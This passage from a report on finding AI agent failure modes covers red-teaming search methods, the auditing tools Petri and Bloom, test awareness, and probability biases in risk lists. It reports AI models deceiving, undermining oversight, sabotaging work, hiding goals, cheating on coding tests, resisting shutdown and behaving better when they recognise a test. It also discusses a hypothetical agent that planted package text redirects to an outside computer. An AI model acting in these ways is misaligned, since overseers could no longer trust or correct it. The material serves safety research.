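1. The program picks a stored test case, such as the one with a score of 7, and a cell to aim for, such as ambiguous documentation and interference with the monitor.
2. The generator rewrites the test case to suit that cell.
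3. The agent runs the new test, and the judge scores the result.
4. The new test case enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the one already there. *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out this rule in its summary of MAP-Elites.

Seven of the nine cells in the archive above are filled (78%), but only four have a score above 5. In the other three, the agent did little wrong even in the best test found so far. Even a full grid can omit important failure modes, as can a full STPA table.

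*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) brought this method to language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming's grid for safety tests, where one dimension could be risk category and another attack style. A preference model selects the better of two prompts. Rainbow Teaming measures similarity with BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences. A safety classifier estimates the probability that each response is unsafe. This estimate influences the choice of the next cell but not which prompt stays in the archive.

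The method works partly because a prompt about one topic often works for another after small changes, so two filled cells may contain almost the same mechanism. If the same kind of pressure works on a model across ten topics, a grid of topics will show ten failures that an engineer would treat as one fault.

The other common remedy is a novelty reward, which needs no grid. In a simple version, each test case earns

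reward = success + w × novelty,

where novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier test case, and w is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose a familiar test has a success score of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, and an unusual one has 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.5, the unusual test wins by 1.05 to 0.95. With w = 0.2, it loses by 0.78 to 0.92. A high weight can also fill the list with strange tests that reveal nothing.

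Two earlier methods rewarded novelty. Curiosity-driven red teaming added it as an objective, and in 2024 Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts.

Similarity can be measured by shared words, as in BLEU, or by closeness between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. Wording is the weaker measure, as Tetteh and colleagues found with hazard lists. For an agent, it would be better to compare actions, such as which files it changed and which machines it contacted. The original novelty search was closer to this, since it rewarded behaviour for being different from what the search had already found.

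Researchers are still developing both remedies. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) aims for a varied set of attackers instead of a varied set of prompts, and *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to vulnerabilities. *Incremental Speciation* replaces the grid with "species" of prompts, grouped by the similarity of their text. This allows groups that nobody specified to emerge, but it may separate prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words.

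A grid fixes in advance which failures count as different. Two tests might both use text in a package to send the agent to an outside computer. The agent obeys the text in one test, while in the other the text causes the installation program to malfunction and the agent does nothing wrong. Both tests fall in the same cell, so the archive discards the one with the lower score, although the two failures need different repairs. Another dimension could separate them, but a dimension with five values would turn nine cells into 45. It takes less work to save every test that scores above some threshold, including those the archive rejects, and have a person read a sample.

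### Auditing agents

An auditing agent can hold a long conversation, invent files and tools for the model under test, and change its approach when something looks promising. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that Anthropic released in 2025, both use such agents. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends Petri for exploring what a model does and Bloom for measuring one known behaviour.

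| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Seed instructions, each describing a situation to test | A description of one behaviour, with examples if they have them |
| What the tool does | An auditor model plays the user and simulates tools, and can go back and try another approach | One agent works out what the behaviour involves and writes scenarios, and another runs them |
| What it reports | Transcripts with summaries and scores, on 36 scales by default | How often and how strongly the behaviour appears |

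Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In October 2025, it reported that models were good at producing variations on scenarios but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and reported that its researchers spend most of their seed-writing time brainstorming possible behaviours. An automated audit can therefore miss a failure for the same reasons a brainstorming meeting can.

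Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri in May 2026. The current version includes Bloom, which now writes seeds for Petri from a description of a behaviour (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*), though someone still has to name the behaviour.

Researchers measure how often auditing agents succeed by testing them on models with deliberately planted faults. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tests of three agents at Anthropic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an investigator agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

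| Source | Task | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Uncover one model's hidden goal | 13% with one agent; 42% with many agents' findings combined |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Explore broadly for unspecified behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Build a test for a named behaviour | 88% of runs |
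| Gupta and colleagues | Tell models with a named behaviour from models without it | 9 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Identify a hidden behaviour through ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same, with summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same, with the best tool | 58.0% |

Agents do much better when someone tells them what to look for. Bloom failed to distinguish the altered model from the unaltered one only on self-promotion, which both did about equally, so this was hardly an error. AuditBench's scoring was more lenient than its figures suggest, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

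The investigator working alone tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Combining many runs raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). The gain was no larger either because the agents often made the same mistakes or because the combining step lost some correct answers.

Summaries from Petri biased the agent's search in a similar way. With the summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries. A list of earlier findings can steer an automated search, just as it can steer a person's, so it makes sense to run some audits without one.

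Agents also misread what they find. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator called it flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. Their best tool helped by having a second model write many varied prompts, but no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit.

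Summarising the results can also introduce errors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test with three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. A researcher with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost when the agent summarised about 2,100 of them. For example, if ten transcripts score 10 and the other 2,090 score 2, the average is 2.04. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts first, as the researcher did, avoids this problem.

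The judge and the auditor can be unreliable too. Bloom's best judge model had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, but the developers had refined the judge's instructions using that model's mistakes. In tests of Petri, GPT-5 judged models from OpenAI, its own developer, more leniently than other judges did. *ANCHOR* (2026), which has auditors play malicious users, argues that existing auditors either refuse such roles or fail to get harmful results, which makes models look safer than they are.

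### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and then the search won't show how the model would behave in real use. One of Petri's early transcripts contained messages dated 2024, which a model trained later could recognise as fake.

Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment that suggest a test, such as odd tools or implausible users, from cues in the task itself. Developers can remove many of the environmental cues. In *Petri 2.0*, rewritten seeds and a filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor together reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but the measure counted only cases in which a model stated its suspicion. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

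*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how realistic audits are without relying on what the tested model says. A judge saw one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. It picked Petri's coding audits 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% of the time when the auditor could use real codebases, tools and instructions.

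The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the main model tested cheated on its coding tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still usually spot the audit, and a model might misbehave only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that even prompts individually hard to tell from real ones did not improve the audits as a whole. Dish, a component described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, goes further by testing the model inside its actual deployment software, with its real instructions and tools.

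Cues in the task are harder to remove. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown. With real materials alone, the judge almost never chose the audit as the real conversation. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations that involved harmful requests also looked like tests to the judge. The most serious failures may therefore be the hardest to observe in a test.

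Test awareness can also produce failures that would not happen in real use. The models that reported clean water may have been acting out what they took to be fiction. In the sandbox copy, the agent might log in to the decoy because it takes breaking in to be the point of the exercise. The company should review a sample of logins for this before it concludes that the checks are at fault.

### Failures that need more capable models

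Red teaming can't show a coding agent breaking into other computers through flaws in their software if the current agent can't find those flaws. Gupta and colleagues expect new forms of misalignment as models become more capable and work in more complex settings. Tests of a single agent also can't show what happens when a thousand agents run overnight and one engineer receives all the alerts.

Desk methods can suggest failures that may appear only in future models, and a red team can keep them as tests for later. Anthropic's brainstorming includes behaviours that may matter only for future models. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it can rerun an old seed whenever a more capable model arrives. A seed that tests whether the agent will look for software flaws when the password fails may turn up nothing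 this year, but it takes very little effort to keep.

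## How a list of causes changes probability estimates

Once the company has a list of ways its agent could reach an outside computer, its estimates of how likely each one is will depend partly on how the analysts wrote the list. In experiments, people, including experts, give too little probability to causes that are missing from a list and can give too much to causes that are on it.

### The car that would not start

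In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many each branch had caused. Their estimates had to add up to 100.

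Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Both pruned trees kept the "All Other Problems" branch, and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of the failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and another 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed only 14.0%.

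That is hardly more than they would have given if they had forgotten the missing causes altogether. Someone who crossed out the three branches and scaled up the rest to 100 would have arrived at 12.8%. The same calculation is possible for the other students and for a group of professional mechanics:

| Who saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" if they forgot the missing causes | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they fully adjusted |
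|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the missing causes, while students with the same tree made about 4% of it. Slovic and colleagues' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people therefore seems too harsh. The groups of mechanics were small (only 13 saw the full tree), so chance may explain some of the difference. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

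The last column of the table gives estimates from other people, who could see every branch. Nobody compared these estimates with repair records, so they may not match how often cars fail for those reasons.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving causes out of a tree can therefore lower the estimate for the top event as well as distort the shares assigned to its causes.

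Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how they presented the remaining branches. People thought a branch was more important when the researchers split it into two, but describing a branch in more detail had little effect. An analyst who lists "old filter rule" and "wrong filter rule" under separate headings may therefore make the filter look more dangerous than one who puts both under "filter".

### Why missing causes get so little probability

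Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates for other problems:

- Availability: people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch gives them no reminder.
- Ambiguity: a cause could fit under more than one heading, so people might count a bad ignition wire as a battery problem when the ignition branch is missing.
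- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have named every important cause.

If readers gave low estimates because they found the tree credible, the estimates would be fairly sensible. A reader who assumes that a competent engineer drew the tree has some reason to think nothing important is missing, and a company could correct the estimates by saying plainly that the tree is incomplete.

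Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity made them worse when a tree's designers couldn't remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

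A warning that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough. The students with the pruned trees had received one, but they would have had to think of the missing causes themselves to give them the right weight.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why the wording of a list matters. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

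P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true and together cover exactly the same cases as A. Then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the parts of an event makes it seem at least as well supported as describing it as a whole, and usually more so, because each part brings its own evidence to mind. Under probability theory, however, the two descriptions must have the same probability.

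For example, suppose someone asks whether the agent's login to the outside computer resulted from a deliberate attack or an accident. An analyst could mention an attack in general or name its forms, such as planted text in a package, a hijacked package server and a dishonest employee. Accidents also come in several forms. With invented levels of support, the wording alone changes the answer considerably:

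| Wording of the question | Support for an attack | Support for an accident | Judged probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both described whole | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Only the attack in parts | 3.5 | 6 | 37% |
| Only the accident in parts | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Both in parts | 3.5 | 9 | 28% |

The person answering has learned nothing new about the login in any row. Describing both sides in similar detail brings the answer back to about the original 25%, although it might not with other numbers.

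When there are only two possibilities, the formula makes their judged probabilities add up to 1, but with more than two, the total can be higher. Suppose there are four possible causes, only one of which can be true, each with a support of 3. A person judges each cause in turn against "some other cause". The other three causes would have a total support of 9 if they were named separately, but might have only 6 when lumped together. Each cause then gets 3/(3 + 6), or 33%, and the four add up to 133%. Tversky and Koehler call such judgements subadditive, because the whole gets less than the sum of its parts.

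"All Other Problems" in the car experiment is a lumped description of this kind, so the theory predicts that people will assign it too little probability. The theory also suggests that the full tree may have inflated the estimates for its six named branches. If it did, the students with pruned trees erred somewhat less than the table implies.

Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it makes sense to ask "in how many of 100 incidents like this one?" rather than "how likely is it?" But the students in the car experiment neglected the missing branches even though they were estimating delays out of 100.

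### Tetlock's scenario test

People who imagine possibilities in detail may raise their estimates even further. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which is mainly about a forecasting project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins's summary of the book, Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes usually made better forecasts.

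Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. *Mind Wide Open*, a Bet On It blog post first published on Econlib (2006), reports that each expert's probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards.

The foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors. They knew enough to imagine each scenario vividly and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, while many hedgehogs dismissed the odder ones. This is a problem for anyone organising a failure analysis, because open-minded specialists are the natural people to ask for hypotheses.

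The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, which *Mind Wide Open* treats as a loss of accuracy. That is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which must be wrong because the outcomes exclude one another. Canada has stayed together, but a single outcome can't show whether a 10% chance of a breakup was too high.

Tetlock's result concerns probability estimates, so it is not a reason to stop using scenarios to find failures. An expert whose probabilities add up to 158% may also have thought of a way Canada could break up that nobody had considered.

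### A tournament that taught people to imagine futures

A later experiment, by a team that included Tetlock, gave results more favourable to scenarios. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on a two-year contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. Within each arrangement, forecasters received scenario training, probability training or neither.

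Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above 1, the error in Tetlock's test. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common biases.

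Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For questions that stayed open for at least a month, the averages across the three working arrangements were as follows:

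| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with none, and those with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant. Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when its benefit was roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question from 54% to 56%. Considering more futures may be most useful when there is little news. Probability training helped throughout, and in the second year the researchers kept it and dropped scenario training.

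This contradicts Tetlock's earlier result less than it might seem to. Most of the tournament's questions had only two outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Participants entered one number for "yes", and the rest automatically went to "no", so their totals on these questions could not reach 158%. No group learned to imagine futures without also hearing the warning, so we can't tell whether the warning made a difference. The tournament does show that people can learn to consider more possibilities without becoming worse forecasters on questions that someone else has defined.

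### Opposite errors in the same list

The two errors can cancel out in the total and still mislead the company. Suppose the true chance that a fault in the network filter lets the agent out next month is 4%, and the true chance that planted text in a package redirects it is 2%. The two never happen together, so the true total is 6%. The company's list omits planted text but contains three overlapping entries for the filter. If the estimators give each entry 2% and add them up, they also get 6%, but the company would spend its whole safety budget on the filter and none on screening packages.

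Listing more alternative causes tends to raise a probability estimate, whereas dividing a single path into more stages tends to lower it through the multiple stage fallacy. An analyst can therefore move the estimate toward a preferred answer by choosing how to divide the problem. This can also happen unintentionally, since a security engineer will naturally divide attacks more finely than accidents.

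An incomplete list of causes gives a lower bound on risk only if the estimators haven't inflated the probabilities of the causes on it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought such a list does give a lower bound. But if the probabilities are inflated, the total can be too high, and a reader who treats it as a lower bound will make the error worse by assuming the true risk is even higher.

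### Making the probabilities add up

The simplest remedy is to require that the probabilities add up to 1, but this may leave much of the distortion in place. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together, a 20% chance that only Quebec leaves and a 10% chance that the country breaks into several parts. After a day of working through scenarios, the expert's estimates are 70%, 48% and 40%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 44%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. But the estimate for a breakup into several parts is still two and a half times the original 10%.

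The rule also doesn't correct for omitted causes. The students in the car experiment had to make their estimates add up to 100, and they assigned most of the missing branches' probability to the branches they could see.

It doesn't suit every list either. The outcomes for Canada exclude one another, but an old filter rule and planted text can both contribute to the same login. If analysts estimate how likely each condition is to be present next month, the figures can correctly add up to more than 1. To estimate shares, they first have to define categories that don't overlap, such as "filter fault only", "planted text only" and "both".

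### Filling the catch-all

A catch-all hypothesis, that the cause is something not on the list, lets people assign probability to causes the list omits. But the pruned trees included a catch-all, and people assigned it far too little probability.

Estimating the catch-all before anyone looks at the list would probably help. If the company has investigated 20 incidents with its agents, and 6 had causes that were on nobody's list beforehand, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next incident. That figure comes from a record, so it doesn't depend on what the estimators remember. It could still be too low for a new kind of agent, and it is of little use for a catastrophe unlike any of the 20 incidents.

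Without such a record, estimators can write down what the catch-all might contain before they assign it a probability. This addresses availability, the main problem Russo and Kolzow found, more directly than another warning would. But if estimators spend half an hour inventing unusual causes, they may overestimate the catch-all's probability, much as Tetlock's experts overestimated. They should describe the listed and unlisted causes in similar detail.

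### Separating the people who list from the people who estimate

A company can also ask specialists to produce the hypotheses and explain how each would work, and ask a separate group trained in probability to estimate how likely each one is. Tetlock's test supports this separation, because the experts who imagined the scenarios then overestimated their probability.

None of these experiments tested that division of labour. It would also leave much of the problem in place, since the students in the car experiment neglected what was missing from the tree even though they hadn't drawn it. A better arrangement is for the estimators to write down a probability for the whole event before they see any causes. Suppose they put the chance of an unauthorised login next month at 3%, and the listed causes then combine to 9%. Somebody has to explain the difference. The list may have three entries for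 one fault, or it may include a cause the estimators hadn't thought of. The 3% isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who think of the event as a whole may recall too little of the evidence for it.

It is also unclear who should make the estimates. At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, some participants thought skilled general forecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions. Others doubted this for highly technical questions, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. In the fault tree experiments, people who knew the subject well were better at allowing for missing causes, which is another reason for caution about relying on general forecasters. Specialists could review the estimates for omissions without setting the numbers themselves.

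### Comparing several risk models

Participants in the 2026 workshop also came close to a consensus that AI needs several risk models instead of one. A model that helps a regulator judge whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Comparing different models of the same risk can also show how much an estimate depends on the way someone built it. For example, answers to the attack-or-accident question ranged from 18% to 37%, and a company that had asked it only once would have missed that range.

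Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging such models and mention Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have probably predicted better. This method has produced well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting, where meteorologists can check a forecast the next day. There is no similar record of forecasts and outcomes for AI catastrophes, so the weights would depend on someone's judgement of which model seems more sensible.

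Averaging can also hide the reason two estimates differ, which may be the most useful information. Suppose a team using a fault tree estimates a 9% chance of an unauthorised login and a team using STPA estimates 3%. The average is 6%, which neither team believes. If the teams compare their models and find that the fault tree counts the filter three times, they can correct the mistake and may then be able to use the STPA team's figure without averaging.

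Jackson and colleagues also argue that models may be useful if they rank safeguards in the same order, even when their total risk estimates differ. This is a sensible standard for a company that has to choose what to repair. If both teams find that a human check on access requests would reduce the risk more than a new monitor, the company can install the check without waiting for them to agree on the total.

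But agreement is good evidence only if the teams built their models independently. If both teams started with the list from the premortem, neither model includes planted text, and both will rank package screening last. At least one team should make its own list from a description of the system before it sees anyone else's.

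## Whether these methods find more of the real failure modes

When two teams list failure modes separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed. A single list can't provide this estimate, however long it is.

Much of the evidence for structured methods is counts. Students wrote more requirements with STPA than with fault trees, and premortems usually make people give more reasons. But repeated mechanisms inflate a count, as the three filter entries did. Even a count of 15 distinct mechanisms doesn't measure coverage, because nobody knows whether there are 20 in total or 200.

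Some published scores avoid this problem by fixing the total in advance. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a coverage score as the number of threat categories, out of six, that the search triggers. A search that triggers all six gets the maximum score even if it has missed a seventh kind of failure.

### The overlap between two lists

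*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes how software engineers borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For example, ecologists catch 100 fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another 100. If 10 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. To estimate the number of faults in a program, two inspectors search it separately, and the faults that both find are treated like the marked fish in the second catch.

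For lists of n₁ and n₂ items that share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team lists 20 ways the coding agent could fail, another lists 15, and 6 items are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 items, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures, the total is 15 / 0.30 = 50, which matches the formula, 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 failures, so coverage is about 58% and neither team listed the other 21.

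The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. Five shared items would give a total of 60, and seven would give 43. The overlap also depends on a judge's decision about which items are the same. If the judge decides that three more pairs describe the same mechanism in different words, the overlap rises to 9, the estimated total falls to 33, and coverage appears to be 78%. If the judge finds no matches, as Tetteh and colleagues' tool did at first, the formula gives no estimate.

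A more serious problem is that teams who think alike make the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 50 failures, of which 20 are easy to think of and 30 are hard. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, without any contact with the other. On average:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each list | 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 | 19 |
| Items on both lists | 0.8² × 20 + 0.1² × 30 | 13.1 |
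| Estimated total | 19 × 19 / 13.1 | 28 |
| Failures found by either team | 19 + 19 − 13.1 | 25 |

The teams would think they had found 90% of the failures when they had found half. Both lists consist mostly of failures that are easy to find, so they overlap a lot, and the formula then gives a low estimate of how many are left. People who share a profession probably find the same failures easy to spot, and Gettys and colleagues saw this kind of overlap when they pooled four people's lists.

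Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If network engineers examine only the filter and model trainers examine only the model, their lists might share two items, and the estimate would rise to 150. Both teams therefore need to examine the whole system, and their backgrounds should differ.

Security researchers seem to rarely find the same flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find software flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched flaws each year. That suggests many flaws remain undiscovered, though researchers may also be looking in different places. Studies cited in the review disagree about whether years of searching use up the supply of flaws. One found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD. An AI company that retrains its agent every few months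 may never see a decline, because each new version can bring new failures.

### Failures that appear only once

When a team has observed many failures, it can estimate what is missing from those it has seen only once. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a team has recorded n failures, and f₁ kinds of failure appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about

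U = f₁ / n.

Suppose red teamers record 40 failures of the coding agent and sort them into 12 kinds. Three kinds account for 28 of the failures, three kinds appear twice each, and six appear once each. The estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

If one of the 40 failures is removed at random, there is a 6 in 40 chance that the other 39 include none of its kind, because six of the 40 are the only examples of their kind. The team's last failure would therefore have had a 15% chance of being a new kind, and the next one should have about the same chance. This estimate is slightly too high on average because it applies to the point when the team had seen only 39 failures.

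It gives a probability, not the number of missing kinds. A related formula by the ecologist Anne Chao gives a minimum total by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds observed, where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. Here that is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so at least six kinds are probably missing.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on many generated inputs to find faults. He treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist and each kind of behaviour it triggers as a species. Someone who has run a fuzzer for a week can then estimate the chance that the next input will trigger a new kind of behaviour, and use that estimate to decide whether to run it for another week. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even a search that has found no errors yields an upper bound on the chance that the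 next input exposes one.

Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer ran longer. This was a demanding test because the theory assumes that inputs are drawn at random, while his fuzzer used what it learned from earlier inputs to generate new ones.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to people who try out software before its release. They checked it on simulated programs with 20 equally common defects:

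| Reports | Average estimate of the chance of an unseen defect | True average | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The estimate, described as a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. With 25 reports, it was below the true value in 47% of samples, and a company making a release decision has only one sample.

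*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to study factual errors, cites a guarantee that holds regardless of how common each kind is. At 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth with 10,000 observations and within 16 with 1,000. With 40 observations, the margin is 83 points, which is too wide to be useful. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases, but a team with 40 failures should treat its 15% estimate as a rough indication.

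Several recent papers apply such estimates to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a deployed machine-learning system will meet conditions that appear in its data only a few times or not at all. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that counting the different meanings in a small sample of a model's answers understates how many it could produce, so analysts who stop after five lists from a language model have probably not exhausted its ideas. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) claims that a few recurring patterns cover most language-model failures within one application. It acknowledges that nobody has yet run the most direct test, measuring how the number of known patterns grows as people examine more failures.

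All these estimates depend on how the red team sorts failures into kinds. If it treats every difference in wording as a new kind, each of the 40 failures is a kind that appears once, and the estimate is 100%. If it files everything under "the agent misbehaves", the estimate is zero. The team should count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would prevent both.

The result also applies only to failures that the team finds in the same way. If the team keeps altering its most successful test, it will find many repeats and few kinds of failure that appear only once. The estimate will then fall only because the team has stopped looking elsewhere. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem because its language model samples come in groups. It averages over random reorderings, but notes that this smooths the curve without making the samples independent.

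The chance of a surprise also gives too little weight to catastrophes. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 98% chance of not appearing in 200 runs, but it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a surprise, even if it could shut down a hospital.

A brainstorming group can use the estimate too, provided the facilitator keeps the duplicates. Removing them when merging the lists erases the record of which ideas only one person had.

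### Catalogues of published risks

A third way to look for omissions is to compare a list with a catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. The repository had 777 entries from 43 documents when it opened in August 2024, and it has grown since. A company could pick 50 relevant entries at random and count how many its own list covers. If the list covers 30 of them, it covers about 60% of the relevant entries in the catalogue. This method works well for finding a neglected topic, such as harm to people who never use the product.

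But many published risks are too general to check against. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises one of the sources, a 2023 review by McLean and colleagues. They grouped the risks from 16 articles into six categories, including AGI "removing itself from the control of human owners/managers", unsafe goals, inadequate management and existential risks. Some of these are causes and others are outcomes. Almost any list about the coding agent would match "unsafe goals", even if it didn't mention a reward for passing the checks by any route. The most common method in the 16 articles was philosophical discussion, and McLean and colleagues criticise the unclear definitions and lack of standard terminology.

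A catalogue of published risks will miss failures that companies keep confidential, local problems such as an engineer who mutes the alarms, and anything nobody has thought of. A short section in a catalogue is also ambiguous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that their own survey may identify few open problems in an area because people understand it too poorly to name any. If the company's analysts read the catalogue before writing their list, a high score mostly shows that they copied from it.

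### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

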